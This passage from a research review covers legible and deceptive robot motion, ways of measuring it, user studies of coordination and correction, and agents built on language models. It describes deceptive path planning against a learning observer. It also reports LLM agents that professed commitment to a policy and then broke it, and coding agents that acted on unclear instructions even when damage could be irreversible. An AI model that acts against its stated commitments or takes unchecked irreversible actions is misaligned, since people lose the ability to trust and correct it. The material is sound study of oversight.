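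A robot that wants to keep deceiving the same person should be honest half the time, at random. Dragan and colleagues tested this strategy with 51 people over six encounters. Exaggeration deceived everyone the first time but lost much of its effect by the sixth, when ambiguous motion worked significantly better. The mixed strategy deceived people most often overall. But the robot was deceptive in four of the six mixed encounters, so someone who always believed it would have been wrong two thirds of the time. A longer test might have shown less of an advantage for the mixed strategy.

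An observer that records past trips can learn to predict where a deceptive agent is going. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that made 400 trips on a grid with five possible destinations, much as a cash truck might in a city. A neural network received roughly the first half of each trip, predicted the destination, and then trained on the full route. Fixed deceptive strategies soon stopped working. An agent that adjusted its routes after every trip also fell behind, because it always responded to what the network had already learned.

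Cao and colleagues therefore added a second kind of update, which adjusts the agent's strategy to do well after both sides have adapted. This kept the network uncertain throughout, though the routes were slightly longer. The agent had an unusual advantage because it saw the network's prediction after every trip.

An observer can also use the length of the path, which is harder to fake. Suppose the hand passes through (−1, 1) and continues to (−1, 2). If the robot's goal is still the right-hand cup, its whole path will be at least 27 percent longer than necessary. If the observer knows that the robot's paths are never more than 25 percent longer than necessary, she can rule that cup out, even if the robot is trying to deceive her. With a limit of 20 percent, she could have ruled it out at (−1, 1).

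## Measuring legibility

Researchers measure legibility in four ways. They compute a score from an observer model, ask people who watch a robot to guess its goal, record what people do when they work with the robot, or give them a questionnaire.

| Measure | What researchers record | Typical formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed score | The robot's trajectory | Average belief in the true goal, with more weight on early moments | Whether people reason as the model assumes |
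| Goal guesses | Each viewer's answer, and when she gave it | Correct answers / all answers | Whether knowing the goal would help someone with a task of her own |
| Behavior | Joystick pushes, walking paths, waiting times | Control effort = Σ (strength of push) / number of time steps | Why people acted as they did |
| Questionnaire | Ratings | Average over the items | Whether a person who feels sure is right |

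Only goal guesses test directly how quickly and confidently people infer the right goal, but the result depends on how the experimenter scores them.

### Speed and correctness in one number

When viewers stop a video as soon as they know the goal, Dragan and Srinivasa combine speed and correctness into one score. If the video lasts T seconds and a viewer stops it after t seconds, a simple version is

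score = T − t if she is right, and 0 if she is wrong

Suppose ten people watch each of two invented ten-second videos, and all of them name the right goal:

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight viewers stop after | 3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Two viewers stop after | 5 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Average score | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Halfway through path A, everyone has named the goal. On path B, two people remain unsure for another four seconds, and the other eight never saw the middle of the motion. If the robot appeared to switch goals during that part, the average would not show it. The same problem arose in the test of the predictability bound, where the most exaggerated path scored about as well as more moderate ones.

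Dragan and Srinivasa's estimate of the chance of a correct answer at each moment does not solve this problem, because they assumed what each person thought before and after answering. They drew straight lines from each person's answer to a chance of 0.5 at the start and 1 at the end. Someone who answered wrongly halfway through therefore counts as 0 at that moment and 0.5 at the three-quarter point.

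The remedy, used in the follow-up to the bound experiment, is to stop all viewers at the same point and ask for a confidence rating, which counts as negative if the answer is wrong. If six of ten viewers are right and all ten rate their confidence at 6 out of 7, the average score is 1.2. If the four who are wrong rate theirs at 2 instead, the average is 2.8, although the share of correct answers is the same.

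Stopping a motion at one point measures its legibility only at that moment, so it is better to use several stopping points. But a viewer who answers repeatedly may stick to her first guess. Showing each person only one clip of a motion avoids this but requires more participants.

### Ten scores compared with people's guesses

Papers on legible planners usually compare a trajectory from the new planner with one from an older method. Comparing ten methods in pairs would take 45 experiments, each typically covering a single movement between two fixed points. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkötter and colleagues instead designed a set of trajectories by hand, so that none of the methods had generated them. They measured how often people guessed the goal of each trajectory, then rated the same trajectories with ten scoring functions from six papers.

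They compared the scores with the guesses using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the motions in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Anyone can add another scoring function to the comparison without recruiting more people.

The first test used videos of a robot arm making eight different reaches toward three objects, each cut after 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the motion. Each of the 640 participants watched the four clips of one reach in order. In the second test, 102 people saw two simulated reaches toward four cubes from one of three angles, with each reach stopped halfway.

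On the filmed reaches, most correlations were around 0.5 in size. Busch and colleagues' scoring function had the strongest correlation, but it includes whether people guessed correctly, which is part of what it is supposed to predict. Among the functions that need no human feedback, Wallkötter and colleagues recommend one by Bodden and colleagues. It penalizes distance from the goal, speed, and the angle between the hand's direction of motion and the direction to the goal. It did better than most others on the filmed reaches and about as well on the simulated ones. Dragan and Srinivasa's score did about as well as the others on the filmed reaches, but on the simulated ones it wrongly rated the straight reach as more legible.

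Clip length complicates this ranking. Functions designed as rewards for reinforcement learning had negative correlations, which Wallkötter and colleagues attribute to the functions' penalties for long trajectories. People guess better when they have seen more of a reach, so these functions penalized the clips that people understood best. Bodden and colleagues' penalties also add up over time. Unless they are averaged over the clip's duration, a longer clip of the same reach always gets a worse score, and the correlation may partly reflect length.

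The simulated clips all stopped halfway, which avoids this problem. But there were only two reaches, so a function that ignored the viewing angle could only get their order right or wrong. The recommendation of Bodden and colleagues' function is therefore tentative. A fairer test would compare many more reaches at the same stopping point.

### When a planner is judged by its own score

Even so, correlations of about 0.5 are a reason for caution when a paper evaluates a planner with the score it maximizes. A high score shows that the optimizer works, but not that people understand the motion sooner. If the values are normally distributed, a score with a rank correlation of 0.5 puts two randomly chosen motions in the same order as people do about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance.

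An optimizer searches for the motions with the highest scores, and these include motions that the observer model scores too highly, such as the enormous detour that brought the modeled belief to 99.99 percent. The score is still useful for finding software errors and choosing which motions to show to people. A score from a different observer model is a somewhat better check, unless both models have the same error.

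### What people do around the robot

Researchers can learn whether someone working with a robot understood its goal without asking her to name it. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues used objective and subjective measures of how well people and the robot worked together to judge legible motion. *Evaluating Fluency* examines four common objective measures of how well a person and a robot coordinate their actions: the time the person is idle, the time the robot is idle, the time both are active, and the delay between the end of one's action and the start of the other's.

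For people who pass a robot in a hallway, Goyal and colleagues used two measures based on D, the closest distance the two would reach if both kept their current velocity. If Δp is the robot's position minus the person's and Δv is the difference between their velocities, then

τ = max(0, −Δp · Δv / ‖Δv‖²)

D = ‖Δp + τ · Δv‖

where τ is the predicted time until they are closest. Conflict-resolution time is

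t_c − t*

Here t_c is the moment when the two are actually closest, and t* is the earliest moment from which D stays at or above 0.8 meters until t_c. A larger value means they settled earlier on how to pass each other.

The second measure is the robot's share of avoidance. It starts from the amount of conflict at each moment,

conflict = max(0, 1 − D/d₀)

where d₀ is the combined radius of the robot and the person. At each step, the software calculates how much lower the conflict is than if the robot had kept its previous velocity, and does the same for the person. The robot's share is its part of the total reduction.

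Suppose a robot and a pedestrian start 6 meters apart and move straight toward each other, the robot at 0.5 meters per second and the pedestrian at 1. Their combined radius is 0.8 meters.

| Time | Change | D | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | None | 0 m | 1 |
| 1 s | Robot also moves to its right at 0.1 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.63 |
| 2 s | Pedestrian also moves to her right at 0.3 m/s | 0.87 m | 0 |

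They are closest after 3.85 seconds, so the conflict-resolution time is 1.85 seconds. The robot's share of the conflict removed is 37 percent. With a combined radius of 0.6 meters, the same movements would give it a share of 50 percent.

The robot can produce a long conflict-resolution time on its own, although Goyal and colleagues interpret a long time as a sign that the pedestrian understood early on which side the robot would pass. If the robot had moved sideways at 0.3 meters per second after one second, the time would have been 2.9 seconds even if the pedestrian had never looked up. The robot's share would then have been 100 percent, so the two measures are more informative together. Goyal and colleagues chose both measures after the experiment, when a question about legibility had shown no significant differences. The order of the robot's strategies stayed the same when they varied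 the 0.8-meter threshold between 0.6 and 1.0 meters.

Whether a high or low share of the avoidance is good depends on the situation. In *Responsibility and Engagement*, Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), who developed the measure of avoidance, give the example of a robot that comes up behind a slower pedestrian. If she jumps aside, her share is 100 percent, although the robot should have gone around her. Their version also assigns a share to "time" for conflict that nobody resolves. If both keep going and collide, that share is 100 percent.

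### What questionnaires capture

Legibility questions don't always measure the same thing. Goyal and colleagues asked people whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot was going. In *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (2023), the legibility question was how well people understood why the robot moved as it did. Someone could easily understand one of these and not the other.

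*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) presents a longer questionnaire, developed with 1,223 participants. People rate 26 statements from 1 to 7. The statements form three groups: illegibility ("I am unsure what the robot does"), explainability, and predictability ("The robot's next steps are clear to me").

In one experiment, the researchers showed 322 people pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station and separately varied how explainable, legible and predictable its behavior was. All three changes affected ratings on the illegibility statements, but explainability had the largest effect (partial η² = .13) and legibility the smallest (.03). A robot could therefore be rated less illegible because it explained itself, even if its movements were no clearer. The questionnaire is better suited to measuring a general impression of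 transparency than to comparing motion planners.

### A protocol for a new planner

Suppose a team has written a legible planner for a joystick-controlled arm. It could test the planner first on viewers and then on users.

Viewers would see four kinds of motion: the new planner's, the shortest path, an existing legible planner's with the same predictability bound B, and a detour of the same length that favors neither object. The last one shows whether any unusual movement would have the same effect. The arm should have the same top speed in every video, and the videos should stop after the same number of seconds, not the same fraction of the motion. Otherwise a slow, roundabout path gets extra time for free. The scenes should include some in which the planner is not supposed to help:

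| Scene | Result to expect from a good planner |
|---|---|
| Two objects side by side | More correct guesses early on |
| The other object behind the hand | No loss of accuracy and almost no extra distance |
| The target between two other objects | Little gain, but no increase in confident mistakes |

Each viewer sees one clip per scene, names the object or answers "neither", and rates her confidence. The main outcome, which the team fixes in advance, is the share of correct answers at the middle stopping point in the first scene, for the new planner and the shortest path. The number of people needed for each kind of motion is about

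n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares of correct answers. The factor 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. To detect an increase from 60 to 75 percent, the team needs 150 people per group, or 189 with the 26 percent margin that Wallkötter and colleagues added for failed attention checks. An increase from 60 to 70 percent would take 354, before any margin. If 95 percent of answers are correct in the second scene, showing that the planner loses less than 5 percentage points takes about 235 per group.

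The second experiment tests for false confidence. Like Liu and colleagues, the team can pause each trial halfway to ask whether the robot has understood the user and which goal it has inferred, but it should make the robot confidently pursue the wrong object in a quarter of the trials, at random. Participants should know beforehand that the robot sometimes makes mistakes, but not when. The team then analyzes right and wrong inferences separately. These invented results show why:

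| Share of trials in which users say the robot understood them | Robot is right | Robot is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Planner A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Planner B | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

Planner A shows people what the robot has inferred, while planner B mostly makes the robot look as though it has understood. If the robot were right nine times in ten and the team pooled all the trials, planner B would appear better, scoring 93 percent to planner A's 87.

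In trials where the robot infers the wrong object, the team should also record how long users take to make their first corrective push, how far the arm travels toward that object, and how much users push in total. If each person tries both the new planner and the shortest path, about 34 people are enough to detect an average change in correction time half as large as the standard deviation of the within-person differences. Some participants should be people who use assistive arms.

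The team could ask its questions in simulation, where pausing is safe, and use the real arm only to measure corrections. In those trials the arm keeps heading for something the user doesn't want, so the team should use soft objects, a low speed and a stop button.

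## What user studies show about coordination and correction

People watching videos of a robot only have to guess its goal, but someone working beside a robot benefits from guessing earlier only if she can act on the guess. Experiments with real robots have tested this while people filled tea orders, walked down a hallway or corrected a robot arm's mistakes.

### Starting work sooner

In the tea-making experiment by Dragan and colleagues, 18 people each filled orders with a two-armed robot. For each order, the robot fetched one of four colored cups, and the participant gathered ingredients from bins of the matching color, but could not start until they knew which cup the robot was reaching for. Everyone did the task three times, once each with functional, predictable and legible motion, in varying order. The researchers told participants only that they were testing three "programs".

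The main results come from the third of the four orders, in which the two remaining cups were close together and far from the robot. The researchers measured coordination time, which ran from the robot's first movement until the person named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. It was 33 percent shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 people were faster. Coordination took significantly longer with functional motion than with either of the others. In the first order, the cups were far enough apart for a direct reach to reveal the goal early, and legible motion made no difference.

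The researchers generated several functional paths for each reach and used the one with the lowest legibility score. The functional result therefore shows how much a misleading path can slow people down, but not how much an average functional path would.

People kept only part of the time they gained. Total task time, which ended when the last ingredient was on the tray, was not significantly shorter with legible than with predictable motion (p = .27). In video recordings, some people identified the cup early, then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Even so, 15 of the 18 finished sooner with legible motion. If the type of motion made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time. This effect seems to have gone undetected in the published test because the test's degrees of freedom match an analysis that treats the 54 measurements as coming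 from 54 different people. Legible motion therefore probably saved people some time, but the complete order was probably not ready any sooner, because the robot took longer than they did and all its reaches lasted equally long.

When participants had to choose which program was fastest, easiest and best, legible motion scored significantly higher than predictable motion (p < .01), and 12 of the 18 preferred it. Legible and predictable motion did not differ significantly on the rating scales, which covered fluency, trust, safety and other impressions. Functional motion scored significantly lower than both on every scale.

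Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, even though the robot had used the predictable motion, a direct reach, in a practice round, partly to set their expectations. Some called the direct reach "inefficient", or remembered it as heading for the other cup at first, which it had not done. Dragan and colleagues conclude that people rationalize, so motion that is easy to work with seems natural in hindsight.

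The correlation of 0.91 between ratings of legibility and predictability is weak evidence that people failed to distinguish them, because it covers all three kinds of motion and functional motion scored low on both scales. The correlation could be high even if people clearly distinguished legibility from predictability in the other two kinds of motion. The online study in which most people chose HERB's direct reach as the one they expected is more relevant, because participants didn't have to infer a goal. Ratings that people give after working with a robot may therefore not reflect what they expected beforehand.

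### Which intention to show in a hallway

In their first hallway study, Goyal and colleagues tested whether a robot should signal its destination or the side on which it would pass. Forty-five people walked back and forth along a hallway 2 meters wide, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a wheeled robot drove the other way. Each person walked the length of the hallway six times with each of five strategies:

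- With destination signaling, the robot moved so as to make clear which end of the hallway it was heading for.
- With no signaling, it only tried to reach its goal and avoid collisions.
- With a fixed side, it chose left or right at random before the trial and steered toward an imaginary goal on that side of the hallway's end.
- With an updated side, it predicted from the person's movement which side she would take, and signaled the other one.
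- With Social Momentum, it used no imaginary goals. It calculated the angular momentum of the robot and the person together, whose sign shows on which side they are about to pass and whose size shows how clearly. The robot then moved to strengthen whichever side was emerging.

| Strategy | Competence, out of 9 | Discomfort, out of 9 | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
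| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |
| No signaling | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| Updated side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |

When the robot signaled its destination, it and the person settled on a comfortable passing distance less than a tenth of a second before their closest point, which was not significantly different from no signaling. They settled significantly earlier with all three strategies that signaled a side. Those strategies also made people walk more smoothly, with significantly less acceleration than with destination signaling or no signaling.

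Destination signaling did badly in the hallway because it made the robot drive straight toward the person. Both ends of the hallway lie on its center line, so driving straight toward the destination is the clearest way to show it. Participants complained that the robot "ignored my location" and "took the same path I was moving". The result doesn't contradict the experiments with cups, because people in the hallway already knew the robot's destination.

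Local custom explains only part of the benefit of signaling a side. The person and robot passed each other on the same side in 69 percent of encounters, which suggests a shared convention. That share rose to 81 percent with destination signaling and 76 percent with no signaling, because the person determined the side in both conditions, yet people coordinated worse. The fixed-side robot followed the convention only about half the time but still resolved conflicts about a second earlier.

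The effect of signaling is harder to separate from the effect of making room, because the strategies with longer conflict-resolution times generally also had the robot do more of the avoiding, which can itself lengthen that time. A fairer comparison would include a robot that moves aside just as far but later.

The results also come from tests of a slow robot in a laboratory. It drove at no more than 0.33 meters per second, about a third of the participants' walking speed, and met one person at a time. Participants were 22 years old on average.

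### Distracted pedestrians

In the second hallway study, another 45 people wore earbuds, listened to a passage and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. The robot used Social Momentum, the updated side or no signaling. Goyal and colleagues compared the results with those of the first study:

| Conflict-resolution time | Attentive people | Distracted people |
|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 2.35 s |
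| Updated side | 1.16 s | 1.78 s |
| No signaling | 0.28 s | 0.81 s |

The strategies stayed in the same order, and all the differences between them were also significant among distracted people. People also accelerated significantly less with Social Momentum than with no signaling. The researchers had expected signaling to help distracted people more than attentive ones, but found no evidence of this.

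All the times in the table are longer for distracted people. These longer times probably reflect more than earlier understanding of the robot, since distraction is unlikely to improve understanding. Distracted people walked more slowly, at 0.96 instead of 1.11 meters per second, but this would lengthen the approach by only about 12 percent. The robot also did more of the avoiding when people were distracted, with its share rising from 14 to 20 percent even without signaling. Comparing strategies within one group is therefore safer than comparing the groups.

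The distraction was also fairly mild. The narrator read only 90 words a minute, and 91 percent of participants answered every question correctly. They rated the task's mental demand at 8.6 on a 21-point scale, up from 4.1. Someone having a heated phone call or looking down at a message might notice much less of the robot's movement.

### Why ratings and behavior diverged

Distracted people's ratings did not differ significantly between the strategies, but their walking did. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these people responded to movement at the edge of their attention without forming an opinion about the robot. Distracted people's ratings also varied less overall, which Goyal and colleagues argue made differences between strategies harder to detect. But less variation should make a difference of the same size easier to detect, so the differences themselves were probably smaller. Even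 that is uncertain, because a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in the other does not show that the groups differ, and a direct test found no evidence that distraction changed the effect of any strategy on any measure.

Attentive people's ratings also didn't match their behavior. They coordinated better with the fixed-side robot than with the robot that didn't signal, but rated it no more competent. People said it "didn't adapt to my walking style". Apparently they could tell where it would pass but disliked that it never adjusted to the side they chose.

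The wording of the legibility question may explain why it showed no significant differences. The question was about where the robot wanted to go, which was always the other end of the hallway. Anyone who had passed the robot once or twice knew that. A question about the passing side might have given a different result.

### Correcting a robot's mistakes

A supervisor, by contrast, knows what the robot should do and has to notice when it is about to do something else. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm whose task was to put colored shapes into holes of the same color. Each person watched 64 attempts and could take hold of the arm and guide it at any time.

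The robot's planned movements would have succeeded 75 percent of the time for half of the participants and 25 percent of the time for the other half. In half of the planned failures, the robot headed for a hole of the wrong color, and in the rest it missed the holes. The arm moved along predictable, legible or illegible paths, and the illegible ones first headed toward the wrong holes. The two success rates and three path types made six conditions, with ten people in each. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn a bonus for its successes, but the robot followed a fixed plan and everyone received the full bonus.

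| | Mostly failing robot | Mostly succeeding robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path remaining at the correction, predictable motion | 5% | 14% |
| Path remaining at the correction, legible motion | 4% | 16% |

The researchers report that people stepped in sooner and missed fewer failures with the better robot. They had expected the reverse, because they thought people would trust that robot more. Their explanation is that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Growing tired of correcting the failing robot is a less likely explanation for the misses, because participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

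Legibility had no significant effect on either kind of mistake, and people did not step in measurably sooner when the motion was legible. This may be because people usually waited until the arm had almost arrived, when any path reveals the goal. In a larger set of data from this experiment, with 120 people, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* found only 876 corrections out of about 3,600 in the first 90 percent of the robot's path. Legible motion also can't reveal many of the failures early. If the arm heads for the right hole but will miss it slightly, a path that makes the hole obvious can even reassure people.

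The sample was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Each condition had ten people, so each kind of motion had 20 across the two robots. Given how much people varied, a comparison of two groups of 20 would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 7 percentage points in missed corrections. The average miss rate was about 7 percent, so legible motion would have had to eliminate nearly all the misses for the study to reliably detect its effect.

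The tests of timing treat some 1,950 corrections as independent, although each person made about 32 of them. If corrections by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the 1,950 would provide about as much information as 270 independent corrections. The very small p-values for timing therefore overstate the evidence. The tests of missed and unnecessary corrections avoid this problem because they use one rate per person.

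Wang and colleagues report one effect of legibility. When people corrected the robot that failed most of the time, greater physical effort was associated with slightly more precise corrections if the motion was predictable (a correlation of 0.18), but hardly at all if it was legible (0.01). They suggest that an unreliable robot should perhaps move predictably, but the evidence for this is weak. Although the difference between the two correlations has a p-value of .0075, it is one of 11 comparisons and would not be significant after the correction for multiple tests that the researchers say they used.

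### When knowing sooner helps

The three experiments differ in what a person could do with early knowledge:

| Experiment | What the clearest motion showed | Could the person wait? | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea orders | Which cup the robot wanted | No, she needed to know before starting | Coordination time 33% shorter |
| Hallway | On which side it would pass | No, they met within seconds | Settled about a second earlier |
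| Corrections | Which hole it was heading for | Yes, until the arm had almost arrived | None detected |

The supervisors lost little by waiting because they could redirect the arm at the last moment. Someone who has to stop an arm before it knocks over a glass can't wait that long, so legibility might help them more. An experiment could test this by making late corrections fail or take more effort.

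Even when it would help people to know a robot's goal early, its motion may not reveal it. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues tested two legible planners, and one did worse than the other on a cluttered table. Exaggerating the motion was not enough to help people who watched reaches for 15 cups or two bottles. These viewers were trying to answer early, so waiting can't explain the results.

In shared control, knowing the robot's goal early is useful because the user can stop steering. People pushed the joystick less with Liu and colleagues' legible assistance, although the task took longer on the real arm.

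### Reading silence as approval

Some learning methods treat the absence of a correction as a sign that the robot is doing well. How safe this is depends on how often the robot fails and how often people miss a failure:

P(failure | no correction) = f · m / [f · m + (1 − f) · (1 − u)]

Here f is the share of attempts that would fail, m is the share of failures people miss, and u is the share of successes they correct unnecessarily. For the robot that mostly fails, the published rates imply that missed failures make up 0.75 × 0.113 = 0.085 of all attempts and uncorrected successes make up 0.25 × 0.98 = 0.245. About 26 percent of the uncorrected attempts would therefore be expected to be failures, compared with 1 percent for the robot that mostly succeeds.

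Wang and colleagues report very different figures for this share, 4 percent for the robot that mostly failed and 7 percent for the one that mostly succeeded, and the two sets of figures cannot both be right. Based on their figures, they advise designers to be more careful about treating silence as approval when the robot is highly competent.

The two missed-correction rates may have been swapped. At the published rates, people should have corrected the mostly failing robot about 1,287 times, but the appendix lists 1,411 corrections. If the rates are exchanged, so that people missed 2.8 percent of this robot's failures and 11.3 percent of the other's, the expected number is 1,409. The share of failures among uncorrected attempts then becomes 8 percent for the mostly failing robot and 4 percent for the mostly succeeding one. The published shares are similar but reversed, at 4 percent for the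 mostly failing robot and 7 percent for the mostly succeeding one.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups' labels were swapped for both measures. If so, people missed more failures by the robot that usually succeeded, as the researchers had originally expected. Only the raw data can show whether the labels were swapped, and until someone checks, the finding that people overlook more failures by a robot that performs poorly is doubtful.

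Whether the true figures are 26 and 1 percent or 8 and 4 percent, silence is a less reliable sign of success for the robot that fails more often, because there are more failures to miss. This is the opposite of the published advice. Silence was still informative in both groups. For the mostly failing robot, the chance of failure fell from 75 percent to 26 or 8 percent when nobody stepped in.

These participants were watching closely, had nothing else to do and expected a bonus. At home, a user may be cooking or on the phone. If she missed half the failures of the robot that usually succeeded, and nothing else changed, 16 percent of the attempts she left alone would be failures. A robot that learned from her silence would treat those failures as good examples.

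### Learning from when people step in

Silence in the middle of a movement is harder to interpret than silence at the end, and legible motion should help. In the two-cup example, suppose the robot is 70 percent sure that the person wants the right-hand cup and starts to reach for it. She becomes 90 percent sure of its goal after 2.06 seconds if it reaches straight, and after 1.08 seconds if it takes the legible path through (1, 1). If she says nothing during the first 1.5 seconds of the straight reach, the robot should stay at 70 percent, because she may not yet know what it is doing. On the legible path, she would probably know by then. If she would also have objected to a wrong choice nine times in ten by that point, her silence should raise the robot's belief to 96 percent.

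But she may prefer to wait, as most of the supervisors in the correction experiment did. If she would object that early only one time in ten, the same silence should raise the belief only to 72 percent. A robot therefore needs to model when people step in as well as what they can see.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* describes one such model, a neural network that predicts when a person will correct the arm from seven features of its motion, including legibility. The network was better at predicting whether and when people would step in than a model that used only the efficiency of the path. The researchers also tested the network with one feature removed at a time. Predictions got worse for some stages of the movement when they removed any of four features concerning efficiency, direction or steadiness, but not when they removed legibility. Legibility may still matter, because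 its score is calculated from path lengths, and the network could recover much of the same information from the other features.

The method also uses the timing of a correction to infer what the person wants:

P(goal | time, first push) ∝ P(time | goal)^α · P(first push | goal)^(1−α)

The weight α, here 0.8, sets how much timing counts. Suppose her first push fits the red and blue holes equally well, but she would be three times as likely to step in at that moment if she wanted the blue hole. The robot's belief in the blue hole then rises from 0.5 to 0.71.

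Combining timing and push worked better than using either alone for corrections in the first 90 percent of the path, but push alone worked better when the data included later corrections. Timing also added nothing after people let go of the arm, because they usually released it very close to the right hole.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* uses the motion before and after a correction. It assumes that, in the person's view, the robot's behavior got steadily worse until she stepped in, and that her correction was better than what the robot would have done next. The method turns these assumptions into many small comparisons, from which it learns how she values different motions. Comparisons from before the correction were best for predicting when someone would step in, with an average error of about a second. Comparisons from after it were particularly good for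 inferring the goal. Combining the two sets worked well for both tasks, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

The assumption of steady decline is questionable when motion is hard to read. A person may watch an ambiguous reach without changing their opinion and step in only when the goal becomes clear. The software could learn to allow for this because legibility is one of the method's seven inputs, but the researchers did not test what legibility contributed.

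Both methods used recorded corrections, so they don't show whether a robot that accounted for timing or legibility would need fewer corrections. A live test would also have to deal with people changing their behavior in response, as they did when Hoegerman and colleagues showed them the robot's belief.

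## Readable behavior in software and language-model agents

A coding agent is a language model that can read and change files, run commands and often browse the web. Like the assistive arm, it acts on a guess about what a person wants, and she can't see that guess. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes legibility one of its principles for such agents. It defines legibility as the capacity to represent an agent's planning, choice of tools and reasoning in terms that people can understand. This is broader than legibility in robot motion, because it covers explanations and doesn't require the user to understand early. The elements of the robot theory still have counterparts:

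| Robot arm | Software agent |
|---|---|
| Trajectory | Sequence of actions, such as commands and file edits |
| Possible goals | Possible readings of the request |
| Efficiency cost C | Time and tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) |
| Observer | User who sees only part of the log |

Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up the project folder", which contains 200 old drafts. She may want it to delete the drafts or archive them, and the agent thinks she wants them deleted. It can start by listing the drafts, which it has to do in either case. Or it can move them to the trash and pause before emptying it. In this invented example, k is 0.5 per second:

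| First step | Time wasted if the agent means to delete | Time wasted if it means to archive | Belief that it means to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the drafts | 0 s | 0 s | 0.50 |
| Move them to the trash and pause | 20 s | 26 s | 0.95 |

The second step shows the user what the agent thinks she wants, and she can undo the step. If the agent is 80 percent sure that she wants the drafts deleted, and restoring them from a backup would take 10 minutes, an early objection saves an average of 0.2 × 600 = 120 seconds. The step is therefore worth a 20-second pause if she would catch at least one in six mistakes in time. If she has left her desk, the pause won't help, but keeping the drafts in the trash for a week would still give her time to recover them.

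Current agents don't reliably hold back when the user's intention is unclear or a mistake could do serious damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions for maintaining computer systems. The agents acted in 72 percent of runs when the user's intention was clear and in 59 percent when it was least clear. They acted about as often whether or not a mistake could do broad or irreversible damage (64 versus 66 percent).

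### What does not carry over

The robot arm on the table chooses from a short list of objects, but nobody can list every possible meaning of a request like "clean up". *AM-Bench* (2026) distinguishes requests in which the goal, the context or a constraint is ambiguous from requests in which it is missing. The user may also not have settled on a goal. In the 11,579 programming sessions analyzed in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and instead refined their requests as they went. Assigning probabilities to a fixed list of meanings can therefore be misleading, just as the arm's 95 percent for the fork is misleading when the user wants a napkin.

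A user and a software agent also share no physical scene. The user can see a robot arm take a detour, but she may not know which of a software agent's commands are slow or which files it has found. Without that knowledge, she can't use wasted effort as a clue. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a user who reads only a summary may miss the point at which the agent took the decisive action.

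Speed is another difference, since an agent can run several commands while the user reads about one. Its runs can also be too long to watch. The 12 researchers interviewed for *Atlas* (2026) reported runs lasting from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours.

An agent can produce words separately from its actions. A robot arm can't swing to the right without its hand moving right, but an agent can write "I will archive the drafts" and then delete them. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked agents how committed they were to following a policy, then put them under pressure to break it. All three models expressed strong commitment in every run but broke the policy in 2.9 to 6.2 percent of runs. The commitments were equally strong in the runs that failed and those that didn't, so an observer couldn't use them to tell which runs would fail.

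### Reading the plan first

A plan preview gives the user time to read before the agent acts. People seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 percent of the plans its coding agent presents but only 3 percent of its requests to take a single action, though this may be partly because a plan contains more to disagree with. Users also pay less attention as permission requests accumulate. When Anthropic put a clearly dangerous command into one request, testers refused it about 17 percent of the time early in a session and about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more requests.

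*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell good plans from bad ones. A simulated assistant planned six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, for 248 people. About half could edit the plans, and about half could correct the assistant's actions. Among those who could only read the plans, 81 to 97 percent trusted the three good ones and 79 to 97 percent trusted the three flawed ones, depending on the task and group.

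Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable, because one flawed plan still led to the right result about three times in four. But another never did unless someone edited it, and at least 80 percent of readers trusted it. A good plan could also fail. In one task, the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and it succeeded 6 percent of the time when nobody could intervene and 23 percent when people could correct its actions.

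Editing improved the worst plan but lowered the average quality of the three good ones from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Perfect scores could not rise, so the drop shows that editing can make a good plan worse, but not that it usually does.

A better layout can direct people's attention to what matters. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, present the agent's assumptions, decisions and planned tests as separate items that a developer can reject or comment on. Sixteen people each planned one software feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of a coding agent. The agents then carried out all 32 plans unsupervised:

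| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
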